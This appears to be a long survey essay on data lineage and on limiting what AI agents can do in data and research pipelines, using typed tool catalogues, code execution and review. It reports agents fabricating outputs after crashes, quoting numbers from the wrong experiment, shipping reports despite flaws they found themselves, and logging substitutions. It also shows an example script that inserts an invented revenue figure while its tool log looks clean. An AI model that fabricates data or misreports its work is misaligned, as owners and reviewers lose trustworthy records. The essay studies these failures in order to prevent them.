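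| a lookup used negative longitudes on a grid numbered from 0 to 360 | temperatures from near the prime meridian for places in the Western Hemisphere | an inspection, after about 14 months |
| a query swapped latitude and longitude | species lists from the wrong part of the planet | an inspection of the code, after more than two years |
| the system logged a crashed literature search as an empty result | no literature | a review of the logs |

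A lineage graph that records only dataset names would miss most of these. It would link the summer-only baseline to the right set of observations but would not show that nine months were missing. A better-behaved model wouldn't have helped with the cache, and neither would confining the agent to the group's own tools, since those tools contained the defects.

It isn't always possible to separate the agent's contribution to an error from the software's. While the swapped coordinates went unnoticed, the system answered a question about an inland garden using a species list that included a deep-sea fish. The language model did not flag the fish as an error and wrote that it "signals proximity to marine systems". In another session, a failed extraction left the model with an empty table of climate data, and it wrote a fluent answer anyway. In both cases a bug caused the problem and the model's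 answer hid it. If only the bug or only the model's behavior were fixed, the other could still cause errors.

### Inventing results when the code fails

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows more closely how an agent comes to invent data. Physicists at Peking University prepared 30 tasks from published physics papers. For each task, the agent had to read a paper, write the simulation from scratch and produce data files that matched the published results. A grading agent compared those files with results that experts had already reproduced. Six agents attempted each task three times. The best, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Full success on a task required a score above 90% on every measure, and no agent achieved this on any task.

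On several tasks the agents fabricated their output in much the same way. The agent wrote a plausible simulation, which then crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the output files using simplified formulas, hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves instead of looking for the cause. The files had the right format, so they looked like the product of a working simulation.

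One task used a standard method for simulating chains of quantum particles, which improves its answer by sweeping back and forth along the chain. The agent's program contained most of the expected parts, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures did not use the simulation at all. They used exponential decay formulas with the decay constants typed in, and several of the figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

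The instructions had explicitly prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift from earlier instructions over a long run. This fits the pattern, but they didn't run an experiment that isolates this cause. They also don't say how many runs contained fabricated data, and the models they tested date from early 2026.

For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent systems on 100 research tasks each, for 800 runs in total. Most tasks stated what was already known and what remained unresolved, and left the agent to choose a method, find or generate data and write a report. A judge agent then checked each run's code, logs, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. It found fabricated metrics, tables or charts in 125 runs (15.6%), ranging from 3 runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

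These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good, but the score covers all 45 kinds of failure together, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge was on fabrication. The figures vary enough between systems that the choice of model probably matters a good deal.

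One of the 125 runs was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials into a single estimate. The agent needed the average weight gain in each group of animals, but the tool it used to read one of the papers reported that the numbers were in images it could not read. The agent assumed a typical gain for the untreated group, about 2,800 grams in one version of its code, and worked out the other averages from descriptions in the text. It pooled these averages with values from other trials and reported a significant negative effect at the highest dose (p = 0.047).

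Fei and colleagues treat this as a borderline case. The agent called the step a reconstruction, and some of its other inputs were values that the trials had reported. An owner might accept an estimate labelled this way. But once the agent had pooled its guesses, the result looked as precise as one based on real data. A p-value describes how surprising a set of measurements would be if there were no real effect, and it doesn't reflect the chance that some of those measurements are wrong guesses.

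### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A later study suggests that many wrong numbers in agents' reports are not invented. It examined papers from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems and set the conditions for success. The instructions required every number in a paper to trace back to a log entry. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents never passed.

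A paper failed if it missed any one of the integrity criteria, so the 114 failures were not necessarily cases of fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the judgments and found that papers failed the criterion for agreement between paper and code 52% of the time, the one for traceable numbers 38% of the time, and the one for hard-coded values only 1% of the time. Typical failures included a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

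The pass rate also depends on the judge. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most passes. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents.

To find out where the wrong numbers came from, the researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the submissions. Once they had set aside settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. They could trace 158 to the right source and could not trace 53. Of those 53, 47 did exist in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and only 6 appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. (The 53 in 211 is not itself an error rate, because the sample deliberately included more of the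 numbers that looked sound.)

One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score belonged to the method it was supposed to improve on. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but in the agent's files 1.57 was a step's running time in seconds. Other papers reported the result of a single repeat as the average of several. The labels cannot show whether an agent picked a flattering number or copied the wrong line. A copying mistake is a bug rather than a workaround, but it does the same damage to lineage, because the paper attributes the number to an experiment that did not produce it.

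Searching the files for a reported number does little to catch unsupported numbers. In the two samples, 87% to 95% of them passed such a search. If an agent's weekly summary for the shop gave revenue for 4 March as 240, a search of `daily_revenue` would find 240, but in the row for 3 March.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares labels. It contains no language model and works in four steps:

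1. Collect each number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the words around it.
2. Find every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to that number.
3. Score each match by how many words the passage in the paper shares with the entry's label and file name.
4. Repeat the search with ten slightly different numbers, and certify the original only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of all ten.

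The score in the third step is:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in the passage × words in either the passage or the label)

The altered numbers guard against coincidental matches. If 0.4581 and 0.4585 match the labels as well as 0.4583 does, the match for 0.4583 is weak evidence of where it came from. In one paper, 0.8749 matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled as the quantity in the sentence. The match scored 0.38, higher than all ten altered numbers. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

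Of the 85 numbers in the labelled sample that the checker certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. However, it certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers. Most uncertified numbers are fine, so a missing certification is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

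In 99 of the papers, the checker certified on average 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, even though the original judge had rated that agent's papers almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge relied mainly on a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 tended to get right, but they would need more labelled papers to confirm this. The two labellers were members of the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

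A more important limit for data pipelines is that the checker compares a report with the agent's result files but does not verify the files themselves. If an agent saved random numbers under suitable labels and quoted them accurately, the checker could certify them. It would also miss the invented 250 in `daily_revenue`, both for this reason and because it skips whole numbers.

### Numbers with no source

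Some numbers in the agents' papers match nothing in their result files. Depending on the agent, these accounted for between 0.8% and 6.6% of the numbers in an average paper. They may still have a real source. Of the six that the labellers could not find, some seemed to come from earlier publications and others looked like sums that the agent had done while writing and never saved, though a reader can't distinguish such numbers from invented ones.

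The same thing happened in one of the climate systems, which gave an inland city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres although the data supplied to the model contained no such figure. The number was roughly right, and Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute it to what the model had learned in training. Nothing in the answer distinguished it from the figures that came from data.

Outsiders often have even less evidence to check, because developers of research agents tend to publish the code but not the records of its runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released execution traces or random seeds, the starting values that let someone repeat a program's random choices, for only 38%. Developers may well hold records they haven't published, so the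 survey measures only what outsiders can check.

### A substitution the agent logged

One incident in the climate catalogue occurred even though the records were complete and accurate. Climate scientists often analyse a group of simulations, called an ensemble, and use the spread of results to judge how uncertain a projection is. Partway through such an analysis, an agent lost access to a high-resolution configuration of a model, so it used a different configuration and logged the change correctly. But the average and spread now described a different ensemble from the one the analysis had started with, and only an audit after the run revealed this.

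It is hard to say whether this was a workaround, because the owner's view of the swap would depend on why the high-resolution configuration was there. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that replacing one model run with another run of the same model can be statistically harmless, but replacing it with a different configuration is not. They want agents to declare the change in both cases, and they attribute the problem to the lack of a stated policy on substitutions. Without one, even an honest agent has to guess which replacements its user would mind.

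Agents also fail to act on problems they identify themselves. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. In one run, an agent forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

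The 82.5% covers flaws of every kind, not just doubtful data, and the researchers have less confidence in the doubtful-data category than in those that rest on a contradiction between files. They propose that the surrounding system hold back a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. That could have worked for the energy forecast, where the agent had already rejected its own finding. It would not have caught the altered ensemble, because the agent had logged a change and not a flaw, and somebody would first have had to write down that the resolution mattered.

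## Typed interfaces: composing validated operations

Developers can set such requirements in advance by building them into the operations an agent can call. A typed interface is a fixed set of operations with declared inputs, outputs and allowed values, and the agent can call nothing else. For the climate ensemble, the operation that loads a model could have accepted only the high-resolution configuration and returned an error when that was unavailable. The agent could then have reported the problem but not used a different configuration.

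### What a schema can reject

The declaration usually takes the form of a schema, a machine-readable description of what an operation accepts. Suppose the shop takes away the agent's code interpreter and database password and gives it a few operations instead. One of them, `load_export`, fetches the web shop's orders for a range of days:

```
load_export
  first_day: date, required
  last_day:  date, required
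  no other inputs
```

A short program can check each call against this schema before the call reads or changes any data. It rejects calls that omit `last_day`, give "last Tuesday" as a date, or add `amount: 250`. A schema can also restrict an input to a range of numbers or a list of allowed values.

A call that fits the schema can still go wrong. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes interface misuse, where the call breaks the schema, from two failures that can occur when the call fits it. In an execution failure, the call cannot run, for example because it requests data for 4 March and that file doesn't exist. In semantic misuse, the call runs but doesn't serve the task, for example because it requests 4 March of the wrong year.

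Sigdel and Baral gave a very small open model the same tool descriptions either as prose or as schemas. The schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse, and the model completed none of the tasks in any condition. The pilot is too small to show how much schemas help. But a date schema can't catch a wrong year, because last year's dates fit it as well as this year's.

### From a terminal to a closed catalogue

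Interfaces differ in how much they leave to the agent:

| what the agent can call | what it supplies | can it put 250 into `daily_revenue`? |
|---|---|---|
| a terminal | any command | yes, if it can find a password |
| one tool that accepts any SQL | a query | yes, unless the tool is read-only |
| a catalogue that includes a tool for running code | names of operations, inputs and programs | yes, if the code can reach the table |
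| a closed catalogue | names of operations and their inputs | only if an operation accepts revenue figures |

The SQL tool has a schema too, but the schema restricts very little. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a server he wrote for Datasette, a program for publishing databases. The server's three operations list the databases, describe one of them, and run a query. The third, `execute_sql`, takes a database name and a query as text, so the schema accepts bad queries as well as good ones. Willison has made it read-only for now, which would stop the shop's agent from inserting a row. The agent could still run `SELECT '2026-03-04', 250` and get back a result that looks like revenue data.

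Willison prefers tools like these to a terminal with internet access because they are easier to audit and a developer can more easily work out what might go wrong. Those are good reasons to choose them for security, but an owner who cares where the numbers come from needs a narrower interface than these tools provide.

### Why the Model Context Protocol does not restrict an agent

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation has governed it since December 2025. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

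Under MCP, a server gives the agent a list of tools, with each tool's name, description, input schema and sometimes an output schema. The server also runs the calls. If an input is invalid, such as a date out of range, the server can return an error describing the problem so the model can correct the call and try again.

MCP therefore gives developers a standard way to describe a typed interface, but it leaves the choice of operations to them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, includes an example `execute_sql` tool that accepts any query. A server could also offer a tool that runs Python. If the agent has a terminal as well, the list of MCP tools doesn't limit what it can do.

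The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but each server's developer has to write those checks. A developer can also leave a schema open by accident, because a tool with no declared inputs still accepts extra fields unless its schema explicitly forbids them. The specification recommends forbidding them. A server that declares an output schema must return results that fit it, but a date and the number 250 fit a revenue schema whether or not the 250 came from orders. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who recommend interfaces of this kind for climate archives, warn that "the protocol layer is not a trust layer". They would add signature checks, minimal permissions and spending limits.

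### How ESFlow works

The most detailed test of a closed catalogue comes from Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, and their system, ESFlow, analyses output from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. A language model chooses the operations and connects them, but writes none of the analysis code:

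1. An expert writes each tool as an ordinary Python function and adds a block of 10 to 15 lines that declares its name, inputs, default values, allowed values and outputs.
2. A program collects these declarations into a single catalogue.
3. The language model receives the catalogue and a request in plain English. It returns a workflow in YAML, a text format for structured data. Each step names a tool, sets its inputs, and can refer to the output of an earlier step.
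4. The engine, a conventional program, checks every step against the catalogue before it runs anything.
5. The engine runs the steps in order. If one fails, it skips all the later steps that depend on it.
6. The engine saves a copy of the workflow stamped with the time, the output folder and the exact version of the tools' code. Anyone with the tools can rerun it without a language model.

The catalogue has 24 tools with 92 inputs in total. The tools download observations, extract regions, compute statistics and draw maps. A typical workflow is 15 lines long and runs hundreds or thousands of lines of existing code. PNNL's *ESFlow*, the project's code page, adds that the tools reject any input they have not declared, and that users can validate a workflow without running it. (The data company Bauplan applies a similar idea to whole tables, by declaring the columns that each function takes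 and returns.)

A workflow of this kind for the shop could look like this:

```
steps:
  - id: load
    tool: load_export
    inputs:
      first_day: 2026-03-02
      last_day: 2026-03-05
  - id: clean
    tool: clean_orders
    inputs:
      orders: ${load.outputs.orders}
  - id: total
    tool: sum_by_day
    inputs:
      orders: ${clean.outputs.orders}
  - id: publish
    tool: publish_revenue
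    inputs:
      revenue: ${total.outputs.revenue}
```

Every tool exists and every input fits, so the workflow passes validation. When the engine runs it, `load_export` finds no file for 4 March and returns an error, so the engine skips the other three steps. The revenue table doesn't change, and the agent has an error message to show the manager. If the agent had added a step called `fill_missing_day`, or an input `amount: 250`, the engine would have rejected the workflow.

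This only works if the shop's engineer wrote `load_export` to fail when a day is missing. If it returned whatever files it found, the workflow would finish and again publish the table without 4 March. The schema would be the same in both cases. The climate group's retrieval tool had a similar defect when it ignored a request's end date.

The workflow is also a lineage record because, like dbt's graph, it lists the steps and their connections before anything runs. An agent that can only submit workflows can't bypass that record, since the engine runs nothing else. The stamp identifies the version of the tools but not the contents of the source files. If somebody later replaced the export for 2 March, the stamped workflow would look the same even if a rerun gave a different total.

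### ESFlow's benchmark

Zhou and colleagues compared ESFlow with free code on seven tasks in river and land hydrology. The simplest took three steps and summarised the flow at six river gauges. The most complex took 23 steps and compared the simulated water cycle in six river basins with several sets of observations. With ESFlow, the language model received the catalogue and wrote a workflow. With free code, it received file paths, variable names and a description of the data, and wrote a Python script. Six language models attempted each task four times in each condition, for 336 runs in total.

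Zhou and colleagues first gave each model a single attempt, then added a repair stage. Whenever a run crashed, they returned the error message to the model and let it correct its workflow or script, up to three times. A run counted as a success if its numbers were identical to those of a reference run and it produced all the expected plots. A silent failure looked plausible but had different numbers, and an obvious failure was visibly wrong. Crashes included any run that ended without a required file.

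| outcome | catalogue, first attempt | catalogue, after repair | free code, first attempt | free code, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 137 (82%) | 143 (85%) | 9 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| silent failure | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) | 27 (16%) | 66 (39%) |
| obvious failure | 0 | 3 (2%) | 21 (13%) | 37 (22%) |
| crash | 23 (14%) | 14 (8%) | 111 (66%) | 50 (30%) |

A person who sees only the output can discard crashes and obvious failures, so they care most about how many of the remaining results are wrong. With free code, 27 of the 36 plausible results were wrong on the first attempt, and 66 of 81 were wrong after repair. With the catalogue, 8 of 145 were wrong on the first attempt and 8 of 151 after repair.

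Repair made free code more misleading. It got 61 crashed scripts to finish, but only 6 of them gave the right numbers, while 39 became silent failures. The three most capable models in the test (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6) produced 26 of those 39. An error message helps a model fix a wrong file path, but a script that averages the wrong cells doesn't produce one.

One of GPT-5's first attempts shows how hard a silent failure can be to spot. The task was to calculate the water balance of six river basins, which is rainfall minus evaporation and runoff. GPT-5's script produced a polished map and bar charts, with basin averages within 1–2% of the reference. It had found the right variable for the area of each grid cell but ignored how much of each cell was land, so coastal cells counted in full even though part of each was sea. This pulled the averages towards zero. By contrast,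 a hydrologist would immediately reject the output of a script by Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave five of the six basins identical rainfall.

### Differences between models

With the catalogue, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in all 28 of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 27. It crashed once because it tried to save files to folders that didn't exist, and the error took one round to repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4, a small model that runs on a local computer, handled most of the shorter tasks but crashed on every first attempt at the two longest.

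All 8 silent failures with the catalogue came from o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Usually, o4-mini had entered the period 1985–1989 as the list `[1985, 1989]`. The tool accepted this as a valid list of years and loaded two years of data instead of five. This didn't cause a crash, so repair could not help.

The catalogue removed other kinds of error. In free code, 24 of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt came from units, averaging or the choice of method. No workflow failed for these reasons on the first attempt, because the tools handle units and averaging. But after repair, three of Haiku's workflows left out a step that subtracted runoff, and Zhou and colleagues graded them as obvious failures.

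Different models often made the same mistake. In the simplest task, five of the six averaged daily river flows by month before looking for extremes, which smooths them out. So an owner can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors. A poor catalogue can also mislead every model. During development, one entry listed several evaporation datasets without their internal variable names, and every model the team tested guessed the wrong name. The team fixed this by keeping one dataset per variable and stating its name.

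### Does the benchmark favour the catalogue?

Several features of the test probably made the gap look larger than it would be in practice. The tools in the catalogue could do every step the tasks required. The models also had to write the free scripts without looking at the data. Many of the crashes came from unexpected calendars and array shapes, which a working agent could have found by opening the files. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better with free code. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts would have changed the free-code results, and say they meant the comparison to illustrate a difference in kind. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who cite the result in support of their own proposals, note that the size of the effect comes from a single study.

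Defining success as an exact match with a reference workflow raises another problem. If the reference workflow and an LLM's workflow use the same tools, they share any error in those tools and still agree. In the open review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee raised this in September 2026 and asked how the team had validated the tools. The referee also asked whether some silent failures might be rounding differences or equally valid methods, since requiring an exact match rules out both. Some of the errors were certainly real. For instance, several LLMs converted the units of the climate model's output but not those of the observations they compared it with.

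PNNL's code page describes the grading differently from the paper. According to the page, an automatic check accepts numbers within 1% of the reference and applies only to the catalogue runs, while people review what the automatic steps leave undecided. The page also names one of Claude Opus 4.6's catalogue runs as the reference, where the paper describes a hand-made workflow. If the page is right, one of Opus's four runs on each task was compared with itself. These differences could change some grades, but they could hardly explain a gap of 82% to 5%, since two thirds of the free scripts crashed.

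The referee's most important question for data owners is whether the free scripts could call the 24 tools. The paper describes them as standalone scripts, which suggests that they couldn't. If so, the catalogue condition had two advantages, tested code and a ban on writing anything else, and the benchmark can't separate their effects. A third condition, in which scripts could import the tools, would have separated them. If those scripts had done as well as the workflows, most of the gain would have come from the tested code, and an owner could get it without restricting the agent.

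The benchmark also provides little evidence about workarounds. Its failures were mostly mistakes in the analysis, and none of its categories covers invented data. The script that gave five basins the same rainfall comes closest, because it fell back on default values when it couldn't cut out the basins. The repair results also resemble what Qiu and colleagues saw in physics simulations, where a crash led to files that only looked right. But the evidence that a catalogue reduces mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces deliberate shortcuts. The argument that it reduces shortcuts rests on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent can't type 250 into a table to pass a check if no operation accepts a revenue figure.

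### Larger catalogues and wrong arguments

ESFlow's results may also depend on its small catalogue and short workflows. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 tools and 403 Earth-science tasks, many of which took 50 to 60 steps. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, got only about 23% of the required values within tolerance. One of the tools ran Python for calculations that the others didn't cover, so the catalogue wasn't closed.

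Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with arguments, the values they give to a tool's inputs, than with choosing tools. Sonnet chose a wrong tool in 27.5% of its failed tasks, while every model they analysed gave wrong arguments in at least 69.5% of its failed tasks. Their accuracy scores support the conclusion less, because only Sonnet scored lower on arguments (52) than on tools (54), and the other five frontier models scored higher on arguments. Wrong arguments are clearly common, but whether they are the bigger weakness depends on the measure used.

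Typed interfaces miss some common argument errors, because a schema can only catch arguments that are badly formed. Better design can turn some of the others into errors that a program can check. For example, `load_export` takes a first and a last day, so an agent can't confuse a range with a list of two days. But no such design would let a program check whether those are the days the manager meant.

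### Fixed commands and unsupported claims

*HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed commands in more open-ended research. The same agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, studied four questions about models of river flow under three set-ups. The first gave it only its ordinary tools for editing files and running commands. The second added fixed commands for training models, making predictions and computing scores. These commands save the settings and results of every run. The third kept these commands and added a written procedure, under which the agent must write a research design before running any model and record every change to the design.

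The team then checked the agent's claims that one model or method was better than, worse than or similar to another. They recomputed each difference and read the code to see whether it made the comparison the agent described.

| set-up | claims that did not hold | claims with code and settings on record | claims with a statistical test or similar support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary tools | 7 of 23 (30%) | 89% | 48% |
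| with fixed commands | 4 of 20 (20%) | 100% | 53% |
| with fixed commands and the procedure | 2 of 41 (5%) | 100% | 83% |

The fixed commands helped with lineage by preventing the agent from changing a run's settings after creating them. With ordinary tools, the agent once changed a training script after some of the training had started, so nobody could confirm which version had produced the results behind five of its claims.

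The commands improved the agent's judgement much less. All 13 failed claims reported a difference that could have been due to chance, and the agent was about as likely to test for this with the commands as without them. The procedure changed that by leading the agent to decide beforehand how large a difference would count. However, the numbers are small, and the drop from 7 of 23 to 4 of 20 could also be due to chance. The agent studied each question once per set-up, and six of the seven failures with ordinary tools came from a single question. Fang and colleagues also developed the system they were testing.

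HydroMind's commands are fixed, but the agent kept its terminal and could write new models and scoring measures and register them for use with those commands. It could therefore add a measure that unduly favoured its own model. A reader could tell from the records which measure the agent had used, but would have to examine the code to see the problem.

### Which shortcuts a closed catalogue blocks

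For the shop, a closed catalogue would block some shortcuts more reliably than others:

| shortcut | does a closed catalogue block it? | what would let it back in |
|---|---|---|
| substitution | only if each operation fixes its own source | an input for a file path or dataset name |
| fabrication | yes, if no operation accepts data values | an input for a fill value, or a tool that runs code |
| bypass write | yes | a database password or terminal that the agent can still use |
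| check tampering | yes, if no operation changes the check or its settings | an input that sets the check's threshold or the days it covers |

Substitution is the hardest to rule out, because analysts often have good reasons to choose between datasets. Some ESFlow tools take a file path as input, and Zhou and colleagues leave it to the user to verify paths and variable names. If `load_export` took a path, the shop's agent could point it at last year's file. The agent couldn't change the dates inside the file, since no operation edits files. A tool that compared those dates with the requested ones would therefore catch the swap, but an engineer would have to think of adding that comparison.

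The catalogue also rules out solutions that the owner would welcome. The agent can't recover the missing orders from the web shop's backup, or use the payment company's statement, until somebody writes a tool for it. The main attraction of letting agents write code is that they can handle cases no engineer planned for. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft new tools and a researcher could test each one before adding it. Without that review, the agent could add `fill_missing_day`.

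Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will build a workflow from the available tools even when the request falls outside the catalogue's scope. The shop's agent might run the workflow for 5 March alone, see it succeed, and tell the manager that the refresh is fixed. A typed interface limits what the agent can do to the data but not what it tells the manager, so it could still report the revenue for 4 March as 250.

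## Letting agents write code, then checking it

Agents limited to a closed catalogue can answer only the questions its developers planned for, and people with other questions work around it. *A vision of AI for data work*, an essay by a data scientist, describes a product manager who wanted to break down the results of an experiment by a category that her company's experimentation platform didn't offer. She asked Claude, which wrote a query several hundred lines long and calculated a p-value for each subgroup. The data scientist read the query quickly and thought it was wrong. The essay recommends adding the missing category to the platform, but people will always need categories that it lacks. An organisation that expects this can let agents write their own code and then check it.

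### The case for acting in code

Code can combine steps in ways that a list of operations can't. Suppose the shop wants to clean and total the orders for each of its 40 suppliers. An agent limited to structured calls has to repeat the same sequence 40 times, reading each result before making the next call. An agent that writes Python can use one loop. It can also use thousands of existing packages, whereas someone has to build and maintain every operation in a catalogue.

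*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea, under the name CodeAct, on 17 models. The agent acts by writing a piece of Python, and reads the output or error message before writing the next piece. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, 12 of the models did best, or tied for best, with code. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code and 54% with the next best format, and code took about two fewer turns. Those models are long out of date, and the weakest solved almost nothing in any format.

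In 2025 Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare both described ways to run code against MCP servers. The servers' tools appear as functions, the agent writes a script that calls them, and only the script's final output goes back to the model. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared this with ordinary structured calls on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools:

| model | structured calls | code | code, without descriptions of what each tool returns |
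|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code also cut the text the models had to process by 70% to 90%. Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance. Two of the three models did worse with code than with structured calls when they had to guess the form of a tool's output (last column). The model has to write a script to handle a result before seeing one, so it still helps if the interface declares the form of the output. All the tasks came from 21 templates, and Rai didn't test real servers.

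Other results are less favourable to code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code as with structured calls, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0% against 78.6%). Three older OpenAI models often wrote line breaks incorrectly, which made their scripts crash. Code was clearly better for large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 structured calls at once without dropping any, but failed every test that required 100, while its scripts handled 100 without a problem.

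In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of two coding agents with a single tool for running code. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points. The agents could run shell commands in every set-up, so the experiment doesn't compare writing code with using only a fixed set of tools. The results suggest that if an agent can already run code, extra tools do little to increase the number of tasks it completes.

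Overall, the evidence favours letting agents write code when the task has many steps and the model writes code well. An owner who allows only a closed catalogue gives up some of the agent's ability to do such tasks.

### What can happen between two calls

Running code against typed tools may look like a way to keep the safeguards of a catalogue while gaining the flexibility of code. But a script can change the data between one call and the next:

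```
orders  = load_export("2026-03-02", "2026-03-03")
orders += load_export("2026-03-05", "2026-03-05")
revenue = sum_by_day(clean_orders(orders))
revenue["2026-03-04"] = 250
publish_revenue(revenue)
```

Every call in the script fits its schema. The script requests the days on either side of the missing day to avoid the error, and its fourth line adds the invented figure. The agent could not have included that line in the workflow format from the previous section, because each step could only take its data from an earlier step.

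A log of the tool calls would also be misleading, because it would show loading, cleaning, adding up and publishing in the right order. One of the scripts that Patel and colleagues reproduce has the same gap. The task was to find a circle's circumference with one tool and pass it to another. The script called the first tool but passed on a figure it had calculated itself. It had to, because the benchmark's tools only return their inputs. With working tools, the same script would leave a log that wrongly suggests the second tool received the first tool's output.

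In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that code used less text and less time than separate tool calls in tests on ten MCP servers. But code also creates a security problem, because limits that the schemas used to enforce now depend on the program the model writes. The researchers also warn that an attacker could plant instructions in an error message, which the agent would read before rewriting its code.

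### Reviewing the code and then fixing it

One compromise is to let the agent write code during development and keep it out of the nightly run. *Deterministic Data Engineering With AI Harnesses*, an essay by an employee of the data company Dremio, sums this up as "agents author, artifacts execute". For the shop it would work like this:

1. The agent explores the data with read-only access.
2. It writes or changes a query in a separate branch of the code repository and adds tests.
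3. The tests run automatically, and a person reviews the changed lines.
4. Once the person approves, the change joins the main version of the code.
5. The scheduler runs that version every night without calling a language model.

A model may write a different query each time somebody asks, but the shop runs only the approved one. The essay still allows agents to run exploratory queries, provided people treat the findings as leads. It attributes most incidents to people treating such findings as reviewed, though it bases this on experience rather than data. According to *A vision of AI for data work*, the payments company Block separates the two uses with one tool that returns figures from agreed definitions of each measure and another that lets an agent write its own queries.

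This arrangement restores much of the lineage that unrestricted code loses. The agent's query becomes part of the pipeline, so lineage software can track it like any other step, the repository shows who approved it, and anyone can rerun it. An invented 250 would appear in the proposed change, where a reviewer could ask where it came from.

A reviewer still has to question the line, or the pipeline will publish 250 every night. More generally, Kuznetsov and colleagues write that "a faithfully re-executed pipeline reproduces its own bugs". Substitution can avoid review altogether, because the approved code doesn't change if the agent puts last year's file where the missing export should be. The shop's problem also calls for a one-off repair, which people are tempted to do by hand, so the shop would need a rule that repair scripts go through the same review as the pipeline.

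Reviewers check work more accurately when they have the code. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looking for planted flaws in research methods was 55% accurate with only the paper and 82% accurate when it also had the code and logs. *A vision of AI for data work* argues that a Python script of 50 to 100 lines is much easier to check than a transcript of an agent's reasoning, and that a figure from agreed definitions is easier to check than a 300-line query. It also points out that data scientists have no equivalent of the code review that engineers do before release.

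Tests can take over some of the reviewer's work, but code that passes them can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found programs that passed every visible test and failed most of the hidden ones, so *Deterministic Data Engineering With AI Harnesses* goes too far when it calls a passing set of tests "a fact". If the same agent writes both the query and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. The essay gives better advice on moving a pipeline to a new system, which is to have the agent write a check that compares row counts and totals in the old and new results before it translates the code. This check needs old results to compare against, and the shop has none for 4 March.

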